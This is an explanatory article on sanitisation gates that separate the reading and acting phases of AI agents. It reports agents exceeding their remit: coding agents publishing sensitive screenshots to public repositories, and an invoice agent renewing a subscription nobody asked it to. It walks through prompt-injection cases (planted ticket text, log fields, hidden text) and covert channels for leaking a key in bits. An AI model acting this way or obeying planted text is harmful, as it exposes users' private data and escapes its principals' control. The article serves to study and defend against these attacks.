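# Sanitisation gates between the analysis and action phases of AI agents

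## Why agents are split into phases and what the gate between them does

A sanitisation gate is a component of an AI agent that sits between its analysis phase and its action phase. The analysis phase handles sensitive or untrusted material and has no tools that affect the outside world. The later action phase can send email, post content, make payments or write files. Everything passed from analysis to action goes through the gate, which removes what the action phase should not receive and checks that the rest is fit to act on.

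Since the 1970s, computer security experts have advised giving each part of a system only the powers its job requires. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) presents the split agent as a direct application of that advice. Language models add a further difficulty because they may treat any text they read as an instruction.

### How planted text takes over an agent

A language model by itself only produces text, and an agent is a language model with tools attached. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to withstand attack, gives a typical definition, in which the model receives the developer's standing instructions, a user's request and a list of tools, and then works in turns. In each turn it either calls a tool or writes its final answer. Whatever the tool returns, such as an email or a search result, joins the context, which is all the text the model can see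 on its next turn. Connecting a model to tools takes little code. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) describes a model that writes a line in an agreed syntax, such as a request to search the mailbox, and a few dozen lines of ordinary code that detect the line, run the search and paste the result into the next prompt.

That pasting makes the agent vulnerable because the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all end up in one sequence of text, and models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text in material the agent will read, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions as if they were the user's. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which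 text typed into a web form runs as a database command. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, where a user talks a chatbot into breaking its own rules. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor, while a prompt injection harms the user. The attacker needs no access to the agent, only a way to get text in front of it.

Attackers can put instructions in almost any text an agent reads, including log files. *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports an example from a technical director at the security company Check Point. He described a firm whose agents read its security logs for signs of intrusion. Attackers wrote an instruction into a free-text field that accompanies every web request, and the agent stopped recording their activity. This is one expert's story about an unnamed company, but it shows why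 log files count as untrusted material.

Telling the agent to ignore every instruction in the material it reads does not work either. *RAISED* gives the example of a message asking the recipient to enter a code sent to their inbox. An agent that ignores this request cannot finish the task.

Models have become much harder to fool. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models running in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He also raised the case of setup instructions that name a malicious software package. Better training may not help there, because the user wants the agent to follow setup instructions. Splitting the agent into phases limits what it can do if it is hijacked, whereas a model's resistance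 to injection only makes a hijack less likely.

### Three powers that are dangerous together

Willison warns against giving an agent the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to fetch the user's private data and send it to the stranger. It is easy to combine the three by accident. An email tool alone provides the first two, because the mailbox holds private messages and anyone can write to it. Ways to send information out are also easy to overlook. If an agent displays an image whose web address contains stolen data, the user's browser sends that data to the attacker when it loads the image, even if nobody clicks on anything.

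Researchers have often used support desks to demonstrate attacks. The security firm General Analysis imagined a developer who asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets from a database hosted by Supabase. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) explains that the assistant had a credential that bypassed the database's row-by-row access rules. The assistant also read whatever customers had written. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes how planted text could make the agent copy private data into a field the attacker could see. Researchers at Cato Networks showed much the same thing with Atlassian's tools, where the data ended up in the attacker's own ticket. Willison's *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* puts this case in the same category. Both cases were demonstrations by researchers, not thefts.

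Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the observation into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate externally. The third is broader than Willison's version, since it includes deleting a file or making a payment even if no information leaves. Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a run, so it might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run unattended, and Meta asks for human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

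Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and an Anthropic study that he reported in August 2026 found something similar. The experimenters swapped one permission request in each session for a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. Anthropic reported a rate of 89% for its own automated check, which still lets through about one dangerous command in nine. A sanitisation gate is another candidate for Meta's "reliable means of validation", but whether it is reliable is an open question that depends on how the gate works.

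### What the split achieves, and how it fails

Splitting the run divides the three powers between the phases. The analysis phase can read private data and untrusted content, but only the action phase can send data outside the system. The action phase must also start with a fresh context, because inheriting the analysis transcript would expose it to the same private data and untrusted content.

Cheng and Tsao tested a split of this kind on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. One agent read emails and could only store a summary. The other could send email but saw only the summary. Of 649 attacks that had succeeded against a single agent, two (0.31%) succeeded against the pair. None succeeded when the reader also had to write its summary as a structured record with set fields. When a single agent put what it read into the same format, 14.18% of the attacks still succeeded. These results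 overstate the benefit of the split, because the researchers had selected the 649 from 22,899 attacks, the rest of which the single agent had resisted, and nobody rewrote the attacks to get past the split.

The two phases usually can't be sealed off from each other completely, because the action phase needs information from what the analysis phase read. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) gives the example of an agent that schedules meetings by email. The part that controls the calendar needs to receive the other person's availability, which is in the email thread. But any information passed to the action phase can carry an injected instruction with it. Willison's 2023 essay warns that a sufficiently devious instruction can make a model copy that instruction into its output, so a summary of a poisoned email can be poisoned too.

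Cheng and Tsao found that injected content still got into 63.7% of the summaries in the full two-agent version. Their pipeline included a small program that looked for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and stock attack phrases, but for the sake of measurement they let every summary through whatever the program found. The acting model received planted text in most runs and happened not to follow it. This is a good result for the model and the summary format, but it is not evidence that anything between the two agents blocked the attacks.

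The same gap had more serious consequences in a commercial product. ServiceNow sells workplace software whose AI agents can find one another and share tasks. A researcher at the security company AppOmni used an account with few privileges to plant an instruction in a support ticket. When an administrator asked a harmless ticket-sorting agent to process the ticket, that agent called on a more powerful agent, which copied the contents of a private ticket into the attacker's own. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The finding became public in November 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). ServiceNow told the researcher that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this problem, so its framing calls for some caution, but the mechanism is clear. The reading agent and the acting agent had different tools, and requests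 passed between them unchecked.

### A support agent as a running example

Suppose a software company has an agent that handles fault reports. The agent reads a customer's ticket, the customer's account record and a log file from the customer's machine. It then files a report in the company's bug tracker, which anyone on the internet can read.

The customer, Ines Moreau, says that exporting a large project fails. Her account record lists her name, region (Brittany), trade (organ builder), plan (Business) and the month she signed up (March 2025). The log contains the error and, a few lines later, a 128-bit key that opens her stored files. Her ticket includes troubleshooting advice she copied from a web forum. Somebody planted an instruction in that advice to put the key from the log into the report and send a copy to an outside address.

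Without a split, the agent has the full trifecta. In a split agent, the analysis phase reads the three documents and drafts what the developers need, and the action phase files the draft. The gate controls what reaches the action phase. What it lets through depends on whether the output discloses anything that the action phase or its audience should not have, whether it carries instructions, and whether the resulting action has a permitted target (the recipient, account, address or file it affects).

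| Question | What it covers | In the support agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Credentials | The 128-bit key |
| | Identifiers | The name Ines Moreau |
| | Quasi-identifiers: details that identify nobody alone but can do so together | Region, trade, plan and sign-up month |
| Instructions | Free text | The description of the fault, which may repeat the planted sentence |
| | Hidden characters and markup | Invisible text copied along with the forum advice |
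| Target | Links and recipients | The outside address; any web address inside the report |

The most obvious risk is disclosure. The gate can delete the key, which no reader of the tracker needs, and the customer's name. The remaining details are harder to handle because each looks harmless and at least one is useful: developers may want to know that the fault affects the Business plan. Together, though, they could identify the customer, since there cannot be many organ builders in Brittany who signed up in March 2025. The usual tools are redaction, which deletes or masks text, and generalisation, which replaces a detail with a coarser one, such as "craftsperson" for "organ builder". A separate empirical literature examines how well these tools prevent a determined person from identifying the customer.

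Agents can disclose sensitive data without an attacker. Researchers at Glow Security found more than 13,000 screenshots from over 300 companies in public code repositories, where coding agents had put them. According to TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*, the agents had to show reviewers that a visual change worked but could not use the browser-based image upload on GitHub, a code-hosting site, so they created public repositories instead. Some screenshots showed billing records, and a gate that looked only for planted instructions would have let all the screenshots through.

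A keyword search is a poor way to catch planted instructions, because a good bug report is itself full of commands, telling developers to open the project, choose Export and wait for the error. The gate has to pass on the meaning of these commands while keeping the action phase from obeying any that somebody else planted. Hidden text is especially hard for human reviewers to catch. Willison has collected cases in which attackers wrote instructions in white on a white background or in type one pixel high, which the model could read but a person could not see. One remedy is to stop passing free text. The gate can require output to follow a schema, which is a fixed list of permitted fields and the values each may take. A verifier, which is ordinary program code with no language model in it, can then reject anything else. The support agent's output might consist of a feature, an error type and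 a version number, which leaves little room for an instruction and also limits how much information of any kind can cross. Where the report needs the customer's own words, the action phase can work with a handle, a neutral label such as description_1, without ever seeing the text it stands for.

Even when the content is harmless, the target still has to be checked, because sending a harmless report to the wrong place is still a wrong action. Permission for a target has to be specific. When Anthropic released its Claude Cowork agent in January 2026, the agent could contact only a short list of web domains, including Anthropic's own. The firm Prompt Armor showed that an attacker could have it upload the user's files to Anthropic's servers under the attacker's account, as Willison reported. The domain was on the list, but the account should have been checked too. OpenAI's *Agent security in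 the enterprise* (2026) adds a subtler case, in which an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription it relies on is about to lapse, and renews it. The vendor and the amount are both within the agent's limits, but nobody gave it the task of signing contracts.

Checks on targets can work even after everything before them has failed. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built a chain of four agents and replaced the one that reviews requests with a routine that always forged an approval. With no further check, every unsafe action went ahead. When a separate policy compared each proposed action against a list of permitted actions and resources, none did, even with the same compromised reviewer. Signed approvals alone did not help against an attacker who held the signing key. The test covered 60 tasks,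 and the same team wrote both the tasks and the policy, so it shows that a correct policy stops a corrupted reviewer from letting unsafe actions through, but not how hard it is to write a correct policy for a messier job.

### A gate used once and a filter at every call

A gate here is a check that everything must pass through between two phases. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run agents on maintenance chores in code repositories, come close to this. While the agent works, it can read the repository but can only queue its changes. After it exits, fixed program code checks the queue. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that this code discards kinds of operation the workflow's author did not permit, limits how many there can be (three pull requests, say) and removes secrets and unwanted patterns such as web addresses. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a further job that looks for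 injection attempts and malicious code before any change takes effect. No model acts after the gate, so planted instructions are less of a worry than for the support agent, whose action phase is itself a language model.

Much of the published evidence concerns a different arrangement, in which one agent alternates between reading and acting and a filter inspects each step. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) calls policing the agent's inputs a dominant line of defence. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) does this with a second model that has no tools and cleans each tool's output before the main agent sees it. *StepGuard* (2026) instead places its guard model just before each tool runs. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from security staff at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, who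 recommend a policy engine that checks every tool call and refuses by default.

Results for such filters carry over to gates only in part. When a filter on inputs misses a planted instruction, a model that holds the tools reads the full text, whereas the text that gets past a gate has already been rewritten by the analysis phase and perhaps fitted to a schema. A gate can also be stricter, because its designer knows what the action phase is for, while a filter in the middle of a task has to let through anything the agent might still need. However, a gate makes the agent less flexible. If the action phase lacks a detail, it cannot look it up; it has to start another analysis phase and pass the result through the gate again. In long jobs such as software engineering, where an agent keeps inspecting results and changing its approach, this may happen so often that the gate works much like a filter.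 A filter's catch rate is good evidence about its detector, and a gate that uses the same detector inherits that rate, but the rate is weak evidence of what the narrow format and the missing tools contribute.

### Three measures and one benchmark

Most experiments in this field report at least one of three measures. Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of the user's tasks the agent completes when no attack is present, and utility under attack is the share it completes when one is.

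Many of these numbers come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that gives agents 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking accounts. Attackers' goals are planted in the data, making 629 combinations of task and attack. Fixed code then inspects the accounts to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

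For utility under attack, Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent completes it and the attack leaves no side effects, which is stricter than the bare definition. In their results, the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, partly because the weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to carry it out. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's incompetence, so the rate can be misleading on its own.

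It can also be a sign of a defence that blocks too much. PromptGuard, a detector, discards any document it flags, including the parts the agent needs. Under one attack it stopped slightly more injections than a rival method, but the agent using it finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports. Safin and colleagues found the same problem when they planted a forged approval in a document instead of corrupting the reviewer. No unsafe action went through, but the reviewing model became so restrictive that it blocked about half of the legitimate tasks.

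The choice of attacks matters as much as the choice of measure. PIPETTE, the rival method in that comparison, trains an agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against it less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of 40 cases, which the researchers had picked because simple attacks worked on them when the model had no protection. An attack designed or optimised against a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. A success rate that comes only from ready-made attacks is best read as a minimum.

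## Theory of how much information a gate lets through

Although tests can only establish the minimum amount of information that leaks through a gate, theory can set an upper limit, because a gate with few possible outputs cannot reveal much in one run, however clever the attack.

### Noninterference, and why a useful gate breaks it

The strictest rule for a gate would be that its output reveals nothing about the secrets that went in. Computer scientists call this noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for a machine that several users share. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands never changes what the second group sees.

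For a gate, the secret takes the place of the first group's commands. Write g(s, p) for what an observer sees when the gate handles secret s and public input p. The gate satisfies noninterference if, for every p and every pair of secrets s and s′,

g(s, p) = g(s′, p).

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic use this form for programs in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (2006). They require two runs that start with the same public data to look the same to an observer, even if their secret data differs.

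Language models complicate the definition because the same input can produce different outputs. The usual remedy is to compare probabilities, requiring each output to be as likely under one secret as under the other. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a property of this kind for a small programming language for writing agents. The proof holds however the model behaves, because the language labels everything derived from a secret. Most work on agents is less ambitious. *PACE* (2026), for instance, uses probabilistic noninterference as a standard but does not claim to meet it.

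A gate that kept the whole ticket secret in this sense would be useless, because the support agent would have to file the same bug report whatever had gone wrong. *Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009) gives other examples of systems that have to release some information, such as a program that publishes the average of secret salaries. Even a password checker reveals a little when it rejects a guess, since the guesser can now rule that password out.

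The rule can still hold for part of the material. The bug report should depend on the fault but not on the customer's key, so changing only the key should never change the report. More generally, the designer can list the facts that the gate may release and require that any two inputs with the same facts produce the same output. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a system that may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even, so any two even numbers must look identical from outside. *AgentSecBench* (2026) adapts the idea to agents by adding an "allowed leakage function" to the definition. Testers can check a gate against such a rule by running it on pairs of inputs.

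### Deciding what to release

Declassification is the deliberate release of information derived from a secret, so every useful gate is a declassifier. Sabelfeld and Sands sort the research on declassification by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. They argue that a policy covering only one of these can still allow leaks. For example, a policy might let a shop log at most four digits of a card number per purchase. This limits what the shop releases but not who picks the digits, so an attacker who can ask for different digits at each purchase will eventually collect the whole number.

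For the support agent, the "what" is a few facts about the fault. The company should control the release, not the author of a forum post. Information should leave only through the gate, not through a shared folder or debugging log, and perhaps only once per ticket. *Agent libOS* (2026) builds a similar policy into an agent platform, where each permission to release works once, for one actor, one destination and one exact message. It does not establish noninterference and cannot control what the recipient does with the message afterwards.

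Restrictions on what information a gate may release are often the hardest to enforce. The formal rule in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) is that a message may go to an unknown recipient only if it does not derive from any protected record. To apply the rule, the system shows the records and the proposed message to a separate language model and asks whether they are related. Although the rule is exact, its enforcement depends on that model's judgement.

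A permitted release can also hide a forbidden one. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss a policy that lets a program publish the hash of a password, which is a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. In principle, the hash may determine the password completely, so a definition that considers only information content, and ignores how hard the hash is to reverse, will accept a program that publishes the hash and then publishes the password itself. Sabelfeld and Sands propose the general principle that declassification must never mask another leak.

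### When an attacker influences the release

*Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) addresses who controls a release. Declassification is robust if an attacker who can tamper with some of the inputs learns no more than one who only watches. If two secrets look the same under one attack, they must also look the same under any other. Checking this takes four runs, while checking noninterference takes two, according to lecture notes from the University of Oregon.

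Myers and colleagues give the example of a program that publishes a secret z if a variable x is true. An attacker who can set x decides whether the release happens, and one who can copy some other secret into z decides what the program releases. The declassification is robust only if the attacker can do neither.

The support agent fails this test. Its analysis phase reads the planted forum advice and the customer's key in the same context. If the advice were harmless, two tickets that differ only in the key should produce the same report, but with planted advice the model might choose the severity rating according to the key. A schema limits the number of possible ratings, but the attacker still influences which one the model chooses. The rules that Myers and colleagues use to guarantee robustness would reject this design, because they allow declassification only when the attacker can affect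 neither the data nor the point in the program where it is declassified. The design could comply by analysing the forum advice and the log in separate runs, so that no model reads both.

The other way is endorsement, the decision to treat data from an untrusted source as fit to act on. Myers and colleagues add it to their system as an explicit operation, which weakens the guarantee by giving untrusted data a limited influence over releases. Garby and colleagues also make endorsement explicit, so a reviewer can find every place where a program extends trust. They prove that raising the trust level of data preserves the guarantee about secrets.

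*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) offers a concrete endorsement rule for targets. Email tools return the sender's address in a separate field from the message body. Program code normally accepts a target the user has not named only if a tool returned it in such a field and it does not also appear in free text. The agent can therefore reply to the sender of an email but cannot write to an address mentioned in the body, unless a fixed rule or a second check by a model clears it. The guarantee for the basic rule assumes that attackers can write only free text. It also covers only targets, and *SPILLWAY* explicitly excludes injected content sent to a legitimate target. The support agent's target is always the company's own bug tracker, so a report containing the key would pass.

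### How many bits one run can carry

Even when an attacker may influence what the gate releases, the designer can limit the size of the release. Suppose the gate has N possible outputs, and the most likely value of the secret has probability V. Without seeing the output, an attacker can guess the secret with probability at most V. An attacker who sees the output can make a different guess for each of the N possibilities. Each of those guesses matches the secret with probability at most V, so the total chance of success is at most N × V. Each doubling of the chance of success counts as one bit of information, so the output reveals at most log₂ N bits.

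The bound holds regardless of what happens inside the gate, even if the gate behaves randomly or an attacker has completely taken over the analysis phase. *L3M* (2026) applies the same bound to agents, where a selection from a menu of N options carries at most log₂ N bits, however much private data the selecting side has read.

Suppose the support agent's report names one of 8 components, one of 4 severities, whether the fault is repeatable (yes or no) and one of 50 software versions. There are 8 × 4 × 2 × 50 = 3,200 possible reports, so each report has a capacity of log₂ 3,200, or about 11.64 bits. The customer's key has 128 bits. Ten reports could carry only 116 of them, but eleven could in principle carry the whole key, since 11 × 11.64 is just over 128. The attacker would have to hijack the analysis phase in eleven separate runs, reach the same key each time and encode it without wasting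 any capacity.

Free text can carry far more information. A 100-word summary drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 1,000¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so it can carry about 997 bits, enough for seven complete 128-bit keys.

Because capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, trimming an already small schema reduces it little. If the report gave one of 5 major releases instead of one of 50 versions, the number of possible reports would fall to a tenth, but the capacity would fall only to 8.32 bits, and leaking the key would take 16 runs. Taking fields away from the analysis phase helps more. If the company's own records supplied the version number, a hijacked model could not encode anything in that field and would have only the 6 bits of capacity in the other three.

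For messages that are hard to count, *L3M* measures the length of a lossless encoding, such as a compressed file. On average, this length is never less than the information in the messages, and better compression gives a tighter estimate.

### Average and worst-case leakage

A gate's capacity is the most it can leak, but it may leak much less. Researchers have traditionally measured actual leakage by mutual information, which is the average amount by which the output reduces an observer's uncertainty about the secret. Smith argued in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) that this average can be badly misleading.

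His main example is easy to follow with a 128-bit key. One program prints the whole key if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints the number 1. Another always prints the last 17 bits. The first is more dangerous because it reveals the entire key one time in eight, while the second always leaves 111 bits unknown, too many to guess. By mutual information, however, the first leaks about 16.2 bits and the second leaks 17, because the measure averages over all keys and the first program reveals almost nothing about seven out of eight of them. A gate that handled most tickets perfectly but published the key for one rare kind of error would score well for the same reason.

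Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, is based on the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. If that chance is V, the min-entropy is log₂(1/V), and the leakage is how much the min-entropy falls when the attacker sees the output. On this measure the first program leaks about 125 bits and the second leaks 17. Smith also proved that when a program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, min-entropy leakage is log₂ of the number of possible outputs. Counting outputs therefore gives an upper limit on either measure.

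Min-entropy leakage is an average over the possible outputs, and Smith considers a stricter measure based only on the most revealing one. By that measure, a password checker is as bad as a program that prints the password, since a correct guess reveals everything. This is too pessimistic for most purposes. Min-entropy leakage also misses some differences between threats. A program that always prints all but the last three bits of the key scores almost the same as one that prints the whole key one time in eight. If the attacker has several guesses, always losing all but three bits is worse. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the occasional full leak may be worse, because the attacker knows when to act. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes the choice between the two kinds of measure as a long-standing debate. Min-entropy leakage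 is the better choice for a gate that protects keys and passwords, because one correct guess does all the damage.

### How leaks add up over repeated runs

Limits for single runs add up, but the actual leak may grow much more slowly than their total. Smith compares two ways of attacking a secret number. The questions "is it 4,071?" and "is it at most 4,071?" can each be answered only yes or no, so each answer carries at most one bit. Finding a four-digit code may take thousands of questions of the first kind, but 14 well-chosen questions of the second kind are always enough. How fast the leak grows depends on whether the attacker can choose questions that split the remaining possibilities evenly.

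A program can reveal a secret by failing to finish. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) describes a program that prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, then hangs after printing the secret number. Several standard analysis tools accept this program because they ignore what an attacker can learn from whether a program finishes. Askarov and colleagues proved that an attacker limited to this route can do no better than brute force, which is impractical against a 128-bit key but easy against a four-digit code.

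Retries can remove even that protection. Garby and colleagues examined CaMeL, an agent system that enforces information-flow labels, and found that its policy check ran inside an ordinary retry loop. Whether the check blocked an attempt depended on the secret, so the outcome leaked one bit. Since nothing limited or tracked the retries, an attacker could ask a new question about the secret each time and eventually extract all of it.

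*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) provides some experimental support for measuring leakage in bits. Across seven language models and three kinds of attack, including attempts to extract hidden instructions, the number of queries an attacker needed was roughly inversely proportional to the information leaked by each answer. Showing the attacker the model's reasoning or its word probabilities added about half a bit per query and cut the typical number of queries needed for a jailbreak from thousands to tens. The attackers queried the models directly, so the figures do not carry over to gates, but they suggest that a gate should not publish an explanation alongside its output.

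A sensible budget therefore covers each secret over its lifetime. If the support company replaced the customer's key after every three reports, at most 35 of the key's 128 bits could leak before it expired. Better still, program code could strip the key from the log before any model reads it, so the analysis phase would have no key to leak.

### Refusals, counts and timing

All these calculations assume that the observer sees only the report. Goguen and Meseguer made the same kind of assumption explicit by having everything the system gives its users pass through one output function in their model. On a public bug tracker, people can also see when reports appeared, how many there were and in what order. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, lists timing, size, number, rate and order as ways for an agent's messages to carry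 hidden information. An agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent, so Metere tries to make leaks too slow to be useful without promising to eliminate them.

The effect on the support agent's capacity varies a good deal:

| What the observer can see | Possible outputs per run | Capacity in bits | Runs needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report with four fields | 3,200 | 11.64 | 11 |
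| One report, or a refusal to file it | 3,201 | 11.64 | 11 |
| One report and the hour of the day it appeared | 76,800 | 16.23 | 8 |
| Up to three reports, in any order | About 33 billion | 34.93 | 4 |

If a gate already has thousands of possible outputs, adding a single kind of refusal barely increases how much information it can let through. Refusals matter much more when an attacker can trigger them repeatedly or when the gate gives different reasons for them. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) explains that an agent may also learn something from being refused and reveal it through a later action that the rules allow.

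Timing is easier to control if the task can wait. Metere's system can add a random delay to each message, which reduces the information in the timing, or release messages at a fixed pace, which removes it. For example, the support agent could file one report per ticket, at midnight, in the order the tickets arrived. The system also gives each destination an allowance of suspicious bits that refills over time, and delays or cancels further suspicious messages once the allowance runs out. Metere works for a company in this field and tested the system against 15 hiding methods implemented for the purpose, so the results provide little evidence about other methods.

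### What capacity leaves out

A release can be harmful even when the gate's capacity is small, since one bit is enough to reveal whether a patient has a disease. The support agent's 3,200 possible reports could in principle single out one customer among 3,200. Ordinary details can also identify a person when put together, even if nobody has encoded anything in them. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left this problem of inference from permitted information out of their theory.

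Garby and colleagues raise a related concern about an optional exception in FIDES, another system that enforces information-flow labels. The exception lets through yes/no values and choices from short lists, on the grounds that they can have only limited influence. With it on, nobody looking at a particular run could tell whether a value was the intended release or a real leak. FIDES's developers left the exception off in their own evaluation.

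Capacity is also a poor guide to what the action phase might do. Choosing one of four severities takes only two bits, but a false "critical" could wake an engineer at night, and a single false "approved" in a payment system could send money to a thief. Preventing this requires endorsement, and shrinking the schema further would not help.

A gate with a large capacity does not necessarily leak. Most 100-word summaries of a software fault only describe the fault. To get a disguised key through, an attacker needs a model that encodes it accurately and a way to decode the result. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found that in most leaks in its tests of multi-agent systems, one agent disclosed a value and others passed it along until it reached an agent that should not have had it. It found no successful leaks through an agent's behaviour and no cases where an agent pieced a secret together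 from indirect clues, but cautions that these could still happen elsewhere. This evidence suggests that a gate should deal with plain copies of secrets before hidden codes. More capable models may be better at encoding, however, and a capacity limit would still restrict how much they could leak.

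## Design arguments for keeping untrusted text out of the action phase

Even a gate that lets through very little information can pass an instruction, because instructions can be short. Some designs therefore never show the acting model any text that a stranger could have written. They don't try to recognise malicious text, so attackers gain nothing by disguising it. Their security depends on whether every route for such text into the acting model is closed, and on how much harm an attacker can do without getting text to that model.

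### Handles in place of text

Willison's dual-model pattern, from 2023, has two language models with an ordinary program between them. The privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to use. The quarantined model reads untrusted material and has no tools. The program, or controller, runs the tools and moves data around, so it does the job of the gate. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the run goes like this:

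1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it as VAR1 and tells the privileged model only the name of this handle.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
5. The privileged model learns that the summary is ready and asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

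The privileged model sees only the user's request and the names of handles, so nothing in the email can make it call a tool. This holds even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model, provided that the user's request is trustworthy and the controller never passes on the text behind a handle by mistake. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only when that output is a choice from a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that it is one of them.

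Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". Users can paste poisoned text into their requests, so those requests can't be assumed safe. Users also see the summary, and one written by a hijacked quarantined model could persuade them to copy private data onto an attacker's website. He was particularly worried about the added complexity, because one programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the other protections.

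In the support agent, the handle description_1 would keep the planted forum advice away from the acting model. But if the advice hijacked the quarantined model, that model could write the customer's key into description_1, and the controller would publish the key when it replaced the handle with its text. Handles therefore protect the model that holds the tools but not the customer's data.

### The right steps with the wrong address

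An agent that uses handles can also send data to the wrong place. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in his pattern. In the example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the correct steps and has the quarantined model extract the address. An instruction planted in the notes makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the controller sends the document there.

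*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler design that avoids this problem for some tasks. In its plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email a named address. A malicious calendar entry can change the body of the email but can't add a step or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes both. No plan could fix Bob's address in advance, because it had to come from the notes. The pattern is easier to apply to the support agent, because the company can write the address of its bug tracker into the program.

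Another of their patterns, map-reduce, prevents text in one document from affecting how the others are processed. To collect this month's invoices, the agent has a separate model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A program gathers the files marked "yes", and another model emails them to the accounts department. A malicious file can cause a false "yes" and be included, but it cannot make the agent search for other files or send them elsewhere. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could do the same by submitting a real invoice. This is a fair reply to many worries about false answers, because the remaining risk is ordinary fraud, which accounts departments already have to deal with.

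The same paper contains a weaker suggestion for coding agents that need to consult outside documentation. A quarantined model would rewrite the documentation as a formal description with strict limits, such as method names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a commentary also called *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubted that this was safe, because a name of that length can spell out a destructive command. Thirty lower-case letters can carry 141 bits, more than the support customer's whole key.

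### CaMeL and the history of each value

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) presents CaMeL, Google DeepMind's answer to the problem of Bob's address. Before the agent reads any untrusted material, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program line by line. To send Bob a reminder, the program might fetch the last email, use a quarantined model to find Bob's address in it, and then send the message to that address.

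The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits its tags. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. An email policy might require a trusted recipient. Willison explains that the agent can write to a known address without asking, but can ask the user to approve a message to an unfamiliar one.

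CaMeL's interpreter stops the agent from using the address unsupervised because its tags show that a stranger could have influenced it. The interpreter does not check whether the address is really Bob's, and a genuine address and a forged one from the same email would carry the same tags.

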